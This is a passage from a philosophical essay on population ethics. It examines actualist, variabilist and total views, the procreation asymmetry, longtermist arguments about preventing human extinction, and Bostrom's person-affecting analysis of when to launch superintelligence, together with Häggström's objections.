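In Alone, B loses the 5 she could have had, but she never exists there, so her loss gives us no reason to create her. In Unequal she does exist, so her loss of 4 counts against Unequal and in favor of Alone. If we should minimize the losses that count, we should choose Alone. Variabilism also fits the procreation asymmetry, because a miserable person's loss counts if we create her, while a happy person's loss doesn't count if we leave her uncreated. In the choice between Healthy and Unhealthy, however, variabilism gives us no reason to create Healthy. Her loss doesn't count if we leave her uncreated, and Unhealthy incurs no loss because Unhealthy could not have had more than 1.

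Another of Roberts's examples, the Basic Case, shows how variabilism differs from strong actualism. We can either give A a life at 100 without creating B, or reduce A to 0 and create B at 100. On variabilism, reducing A to 0 involves a large loss that counts, while leaving B uncreated involves no loss that counts. Spencer accepts the strong actualist's verdict that if we do create B, both options are permissible, because B is then actual and her gain matches A's loss. I would find that hard to accept, as would anyone who thinks that existing people have first claim on our help, since we would have ruined A's life for the sake of someone who need never have existed.

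Variabilism has the unusual consequence that the comparison between two outcomes can depend on a third. Without Equal, B could not have had more than 1, so Unequal involves no loss and is better than Alone. Unequal may not be better than Alone if Equal is also available. Roberts denies that this is inconsistent, because the facts about a world include what the people in it could have done. A world in which they could have given B more is therefore a different world from one in which they could not, even if everyone's welfare is the same in both, so no pair of worlds is ranked in two ways. This removes the contradiction, but some philosophers will still think that only what happens in two outcomes should determine which is better. Variabilism is also incomplete because, as Thornley points out, it identifies which losses matter but not how they determine what we ought to do.

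### A choice in two steps

Gustafsson objects that ignoring merely possible people can be bad for actual people by the actualist's own standard. He starts by combining Quine's restriction with utilitarianism, so that we should maximize the total welfare of actual people. In his Case One, you first choose between going "up" and "down". If you go up, only Alice will exist. If you go down, Bob is guaranteed to exist and you face a second choice.

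| What you do | Alice's welfare | Bob's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Go up | 3 | Does not exist |
| Go down, then up | 2 | 5 |
| Go down, then down | 4 | 1 |

Gustafsson stipulates that you will go up at the first choice and that you would go up at the second if you reached it. You know this in advance, and at the first choice you cannot control what you would do later.

If you reached the second choice, Alice and Bob would both be actual, so both would count. Going up would give them a total of 7 and going down only 5, so you ought to go up. At the first choice, you will in fact go up, so Bob will never exist and only Alice counts. Going up gives her 3. Going down would give her 2, because you would then go up at the second choice. You therefore ought to go up at the first choice.

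But Alice would have had 4 if you had gone down twice. She is the only person who counts, and by doing what the theory requires at each step, you have left her worse off than she could have been. Gustafsson thinks no acceptable theory can have this result.

The argument works without adding up welfare. At the second choice, it only has to assume that it makes no difference which of two people who count gets which level. An outcome in which Alice has 2 and Bob has 5 is then as good as one in which Alice has 5 and Bob has 2, which would be better for both of them than Alice having 4 and Bob having 1. But the order of the choices is essential. If you could pick any of the three outcomes at once, strong actualism would give only the familiar result that what you ought to do depends on what you do.

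An actualist might object that if you had gone down twice, Bob would have existed and his interests would have counted. Gustafsson answers that you do not in fact go down, so Bob's interests are irrelevant on the actualist's own view. The actualist could instead count only Alice at both choices, because only she exists in the world that is really actual. That would favour the outcome in which Alice gets 4, but someone who reached the second choice would have no way of knowing that their world was not the actual one. Counting only Alice would also have ugly results, since if she would get 2 either way at the second choice, nothing would count against leaving Bob at 1 rather than 5.

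A better reply is that 4 was not really available to Alice at the first choice, because you could not then control what you would do later. You could only predict that going down would leave her with 2, and going up protected her from that. Alice does even worse on the total view, on which you should go down and then up, leaving her with 2. But a total utilitarian can justify this by Bob's gain, whereas the actualist says only Alice counts and still cannot endorse, at each step, the choices that would be best for her.

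In Gustafsson's Case Two, going up leaves Alice alone at 2, while going down leads to a choice between Alice at 1 with Bob at 7 and Alice alone at 3. The same reasoning therefore leads to Alice alone at 2, when she could have been alone at 3. Deontic possibilism does not remove the problem. On that view, you should go down in Case One to get 4 for Alice, but once Bob's existence is guaranteed, you should go up. This gives Alice 2, when going up at the start would have given her 3.

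### What it costs to count everyone

These arguments support giving merely possible people some weight, but giving them full weight raises problems too. On the total view, one outcome is better than another whenever it contains more welfare, no matter whose it is. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* how this leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of one trillion, so more than a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each would be better, even though their lives would be barely worth living.

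If we must always do what is best, the total view also makes heavy demands on people who already exist. If we can either raise someone's welfare by 20 or create a new person with a welfare of 21, we must create the new person. Thornley considers a case in which everyone alive is set to have a wonderful life, but could give up nearly all of that welfare to create enough people with lives barely worth living to increase total welfare. On the total view, they would have to make the sacrifice. Person-affecting views generally don't have these requirements, which is a large part of their appeal.

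A possibilist can reject the total view, but the alternatives have problems too. Suppose a hundred people have a welfare of 50 and we must add either one person at −10 or a hundred people at 10. Adding the miserable person reduces the average to about 49, while adding the happy people reduces it to 30, so the average view favours creating the miserable person. A critical-level view with a baseline of 30 gives the same verdict. Greaves describes impossibility theorems showing that every theory of this kind violates at least one principle that seems compelling. The Repugnant Conclusion alone therefore does not rule out the total view. A possibilist can also accept the total view about which outcomes are better but deny that we are always obliged to bring about the best one.

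Thornley argues that person-affecting views face versions of the same problems in imagined cases where people split, like amoebae, into successors who each have everything that matters in survival. If the successors don't count fully, we neglect what is good for the person who splits. If they do, we could be required to replace people who have wonderful lives with vast numbers of successors whose lives are barely worth living.

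Some defenders of person-affecting views reply that ethics need not supply one ranking that covers both existing and possible people. We can ask what would best serve everyone's interests when the population is fixed, but that question may have no single answer when our choice determines how many people there will be and what they will want. Someone could then devote herself mainly to people who exist or are sure to exist, and accept only minimal duties concerning those she might create. For example, she should not create a miserable child, or choose a much less happy child when she could have a happier one with almost no sacrifice. This is roughly the common-sense view of having children, on which there are a few things parents must not do but they are otherwise largely free to choose.

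This makes it less of a problem that person-affecting theories give no complete and consistent account of what is best for possible people. But the reply works only if there is no objective fact about which outcome is best overall, and many philosophers would dispute that. It also gives up strict actualism. If we must create Healthy rather than Unhealthy when doing so requires no sacrifice from us, then the life Healthy would have had counts against creating Unhealthy, even if Healthy never exists.

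## If merely possible people do not count, how much does preventing human extinction matter?

Longtermists often appeal to the enormous number of people who could live after us. Thornley illustrates their argument with a choice between two charities. If you give $4,500 to the Against Malaria Foundation, you will save a child who goes on to live another 70 years. If you give it to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, you will raise the chance that humanity survives this century by about 10⁻¹⁶. If humanity survives, you expect 10¹⁷ people to live good lives of about 70 years each. The nuclear donation therefore adds 10 lives in expectation (10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁷), or 700 years of good life, ten times what the malaria donation adds.

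Some objections to this argument do not depend on actualism. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that if we are ignorant enough about whether the long-term future will be good or bad overall, certain global health charities are more cost-effective than reducing existential risk. Alexandrie and Eden's *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025) concludes that it is not in standard population models, even if present and future people count equally.

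An actualist could accept all of Thornley's numbers. She could also accept a central claim of *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. But she rejects the assumption that good lives count in favour of an outcome even if nobody ever lives them. If humanity dies out, the 10¹⁷ people never exist, and she does not think their missing lives were a reason to prevent extinction. If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive now, the nuclear donation saves less than a millionth of a life in expectation, so the malaria donation is far better.

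In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) suggest that merely possible people might have a claim to be brought into existence. They draw on Derek Parfit's idea that coming into existence can be good for a person even if it is not better for her than never existing. But an actualist could agree that existence would be good for these people and still deny that this matters if they never exist.

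### Three cases of preventing extinction

Strong actualists count future generations if we prevent extinction, because those generations are then actual. Suppose that if we prevented extinction, future people would all have good lives, with a total welfare of 1,000. The table gives the permissible options in three cases, which differ in how prevention affects present people. It assumes Comparability and that we can add up different people's welfare.

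| Effect of prevention on present people's total welfare | Strong actualism, if we prevent extinction | Strong actualism, if we allow extinction | Weak actualism, whatever we do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (100 either way) | Only preventing it | Both | Both |
| Lowers it from 100 to 99 | Only preventing it | Only allowing it | Both |
| Raises it from 60 to 100 | Only preventing it | Only preventing it | Only preventing it |

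When preventing extinction would leave present people slightly worse off, strong actualism implies that whichever option we take is the one we are required to take. If we prevent extinction, present and future people all count, and together they have 1,099 rather than 100. If we allow it, only present people count, and they have 100 rather than 99. Whatever we do will therefore be right, but the theory does not help us decide. Weak actualists permit both options, because each is best for the people who would exist if we chose it.

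Cohen's subjective actualism does imply an answer in this case, but the answer is hard to accept. If we prevent extinction, we should expect actual people to fall 1 short of what they could have had, and if we allow it, we should expect no shortfall, so on Cohen's theory we should allow it. Thornley describes a more extreme case, in which everyone now alive will have a wonderful life whatever happens, but there will be no future generations unless you scratch your finger. If the scratch hurts even slightly, Cohen's theory implies that you should not do it.

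An actualist could argue that allowing extinction is permissible for the same reason that not creating Joy is. If humanity dies out, nobody exists to wish it had survived, and if it survives, the people with good lives are glad to be alive. This argument makes preventing extinction less urgent than on the total view, but it doesn't imply that we should bring extinction about. It also assumes that nobody already alive has anything at stake.

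In the third case, extinction would cut short the lives of people who already exist, so actualists and longtermists agree that we must prevent it. They can still disagree about how much effort this is worth. If we allow extinction, the loss that counts is 40 units of welfare according to strong actualists, but 1,040 on the total view.

### Hard and soft views

Many person-affecting theorists agree that we need not create happy people but disagree about whether we may do so if it makes others worse off. On *hard* views, we may not make people who exist anyway worse off to create good lives. On *soft* views, we may if the new lives are good enough, although we never have to. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, gives an example in which Adam can have a welfare of 10 alone, or 9 alongside Eve and Cain, who would also have 9. He suggests thinking of Adam as the present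 generation. A hard theorist says Adam must remain alone, and a soft theorist permits either option.

The hard verdict forbids the sacrifice for people who need never exist. This is stronger than the claim that nobody should have to make such a sacrifice, which might seem obvious. Thomas also compares Adam's choice with one that involves only Eve. Suppose we can either give Eve a one-in-three chance of existing with a welfare of 10 or ensure that she exists with 9. Both options seem permissible, and Roberts agrees. Yet if we treat a one-in-three chance for one person like a certainty for one person out of three, this is the same choice as Adam's. Thomas does not think this settles the matter, and he develops theories of both kinds.

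The case for hard views is stronger when the sacrifice is large. Suppose everyone now alive could slightly raise the chance of a future with 10¹⁷ wonderful lives by reducing their own life from wonderful to barely worth living. On the total view, they must make this sacrifice if it raises the chance by more than about eight in a hundred million, which is eight billion divided by 10¹⁷. (Thornley gives eight in ten million, but the lower figure follows from his own numbers.) Hard views forbid the sacrifice even if it is certain to succeed, and soft views at most permit it.

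In reply, Thornley returns to his imagined people who split like amoebae. If person-affecting theorists count the successors fully, add up their welfare and maximize its expected value, they too must require the present generation to ruin their lives for a tiny chance of a long future. Thornley finds this about as implausible as the original verdict. He concludes that the problem is the enormous sacrifice and the tiny chance of success, and has little to do with whether the people who would benefit are merely possible. This is not entirely convincing, because asking people to gamble for their own future seems less objectionable than asking them to do so for strangers who may never exist.

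### Does the asymmetry favour extinction?

Any long future will contain some miserable people. If their misery counts against creating them and other people's happiness counts for nothing, the procreation asymmetry seems to favour extinction. Nils Holtug, whom Knutsson quotes, imagines that the last few people on earth can either repopulate it or have no children, and will be equally happy either way. Some of their billions of descendants would surely be miserable, so it seems they should have no children.

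Thomas thinks that a theory with this implication would also forbid almost all procreation. Suppose Eve would have a welfare of 100 if a coin landed heads or tails, but −1 if it landed on its edge. If only possible misery counts, we must not create her, or nearly any other child, since every child has some chance of a bad life. Thomas proposes instead that good lives can *offset* bad ones. Happy people can make it permissible, but never obligatory, to create a population that includes some miserable people. Holtug's last people may then repopulate the earth, provided that their descendants would have good lives on average, but they may also let humanity end.

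In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023), Mogensen questions the argument's assumption that something bad and something neutral must add up to something bad. He compares outcomes like these:

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | Never exists | Never exists |
| Modest | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Mixed seems better than Modest, because Csaba gains 4 and Beom-seok loses only 2. If adding good lives is neutral, then Small is not better than Modest. So Small is not better than Mixed either, because if it were, it would also be better than Modest. Adding a miserable life along with a good one therefore need not make things worse.

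But the neutrality of good lives can cancel good things as well as bad ones. Suppose Afryea could exist alone with a welfare of 5, or have 6 while Beom-seok has 1, or they could both have 5. If adding Beom-seok is neutral, both having 5 is not better than Afryea having 5 alone. But both having 5 seems better than the unequal outcome, since it is more equal and has a higher total. So the unequal outcome cannot be better than Afryea having 5 alone, even though it gives her more and adds a good life. Mogensen concludes that even if human survival is valuable for some other reason, extinction might not be worse, because the neutrality of the extra lives could cancel that value. "Would a world without us be worse?" is his shorter version of this discussion, written for the Oxford collection *Essays on Longtermism*.

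Strong actualists can avoid this last result. Mogensen's argument relies on a single ranking of outcomes that stays the same no matter who turns out to exist. If Beom-seok never exists, strong actualists ignore his welfare, so they deny that it is better for Afryea and Beom-seok to have 5 each than for Afryea to have 6 and Beom-seok 1. They can therefore say that we must prevent extinction when doing so benefits present people, however many other people it would create.

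### Which longtermist aims survive?

The examples so far mostly assume that we know what our choices will bring about, but in practice we can only change the odds. Thomas extends the asymmetry to risky choices using three principles. First, what matters about each person is the chance that she would get one level of welfare under one option and another level under the alternative. Second, in each possible state of the world, it makes no difference which people get which levels. Third, multiplying the number of people affected, while keeping the pattern of gains and losses the same, does not change what we should do. Together these principles imply that what we should do in every choice without risk determines what we should do in risky ones.

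Thomas applies four theories of this kind to a choice about the long-term future. If we do nothing, humanity will probably have a great future with 10²⁰ flourishing people, but there is a small chance of extinction and an equal chance of a "drab" future, in which just as many people have lives that are on average barely worth living. We could replace either the possible extinction or the drab future with a great future, and either would require the same sacrifice from present people. The great future that replaces the drab one would contain different people. Thomas assumes both improvements add the same expected welfare, and that the bad lives in the drab future matter more in expectation than the sacrifice by present people.

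| Type of view | Permissible options |
|---|---|
| Narrow and soft | Remove the extinction risk or improve the drab future |
| Narrow and hard | Only improve the drab future |
| Wide and soft | Remove the extinction risk or improve the drab future |
| Wide and hard | Only improve the drab future |

None of these views requires us to remove the extinction risk, and Thomas thinks it would be difficult to adjust the example so that any would. But all four forbid us to do nothing. He does describe another narrow, hard view that would require it. His theories are comparativist, not actualist, but they show that someone can accept the asymmetry and still care a great deal about the distant future.

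Preventing bad future lives is the aim with the widest support. Thomas says that a great many views favour reducing their number and severity, even if this requires sacrifices from the present generation. Strong and weak actualism are awkward exceptions. As in Wilma's choice about whether to create someone with a hellish life, both views imply that we act wrongly by preventing awful lives if doing so burdens present people even slightly. To avoid this, an actualist needs a theory that also counts the misery we prevent, such as Cohen's.

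Making good future lives better is more controversial because of the non-identity problem. Wide views still favour the happier population, but on narrow views, making present people even slightly worse off can be enough to rule out the improvement.

All of these views give us a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill the eight billion or so people now alive. Reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives in expectation. This may justify considerable spending, but on these views preventing extinction is comparable to other ways of saving lives. They also give us no special reason to prevent extinction that happens without shortening or worsening anyone's life, for example because people stop having children.

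Someone who leans towards actualism might still prioritize preventing extinction because she could be wrong. In the case where prevention reduces present people's welfare by 1 unit, the net gain on the total view is 999. If she is only 1% confident in the total view and 99% confident in a view that counts present people alone, the expected gain is about 10 and the expected loss about 1. The main weakness of this argument is its assumption that a unit of value on one theory is worth the same as a unit on the other. Mogensen discusses a proposal by William MacAskill and colleagues to rescale theories that have no common unit, so that theories held with equal confidence have equal influence. If we do this separately for each choice, both theories have the same amount at stake whenever there are only two options, so the view held with 99% confidence determines the choice. Rozendal (2019), in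 *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, adds that uncertainty between total and asymmetric views makes it hard to assess the expected value of even a single possible future.

### When to launch superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) applies a person-affecting view to the question of when to launch AI that far surpasses human abilities. Bostrom supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 more years on average. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. If the probability of failure is *x*, launching now rather than never raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or *x* is below about 97%.

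This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success would raise people's remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the acceptable risk falls to about 33%. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the technology safer. People would continue to die of other causes during a delay, so in his basic model the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Giving less weight to later benefits generally makes the best delay longer, but it can favour launching sooner if life after a successful launch would be much better than life now.

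Bostrom counts only existing people, so his view is closer to presentism than to actualism. If we delay and humanity survives, strong actualists also count the lives of later generations as a reason to have waited, since an early launch might have prevented those people from existing. If we launch and everybody dies, no later generations exist, so only present people count. An actualist therefore can't simply adopt Bostrom's threshold.

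Bostrom leaves the impersonal perspective, which includes all possible future generations, for later work. He notes that his 2003 paper found that, from that perspective, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. He also says his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy, partly because attempts to pause AI development could backfire.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is unpersuaded by these qualifications. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and postponing the one that includes future generations. He also objects that many people alive today care about those who will come after them. Bostrom considers people's concern only for others who already exist, and suggests that the concern of the old for the young and of the young for the old roughly cancels out. Concern for future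 generations would not cancel out in this way, and even a presentist could count it if she thinks people are worse off when the things they care about are destroyed.

Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should take such a risk on humanity's behalf without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent.
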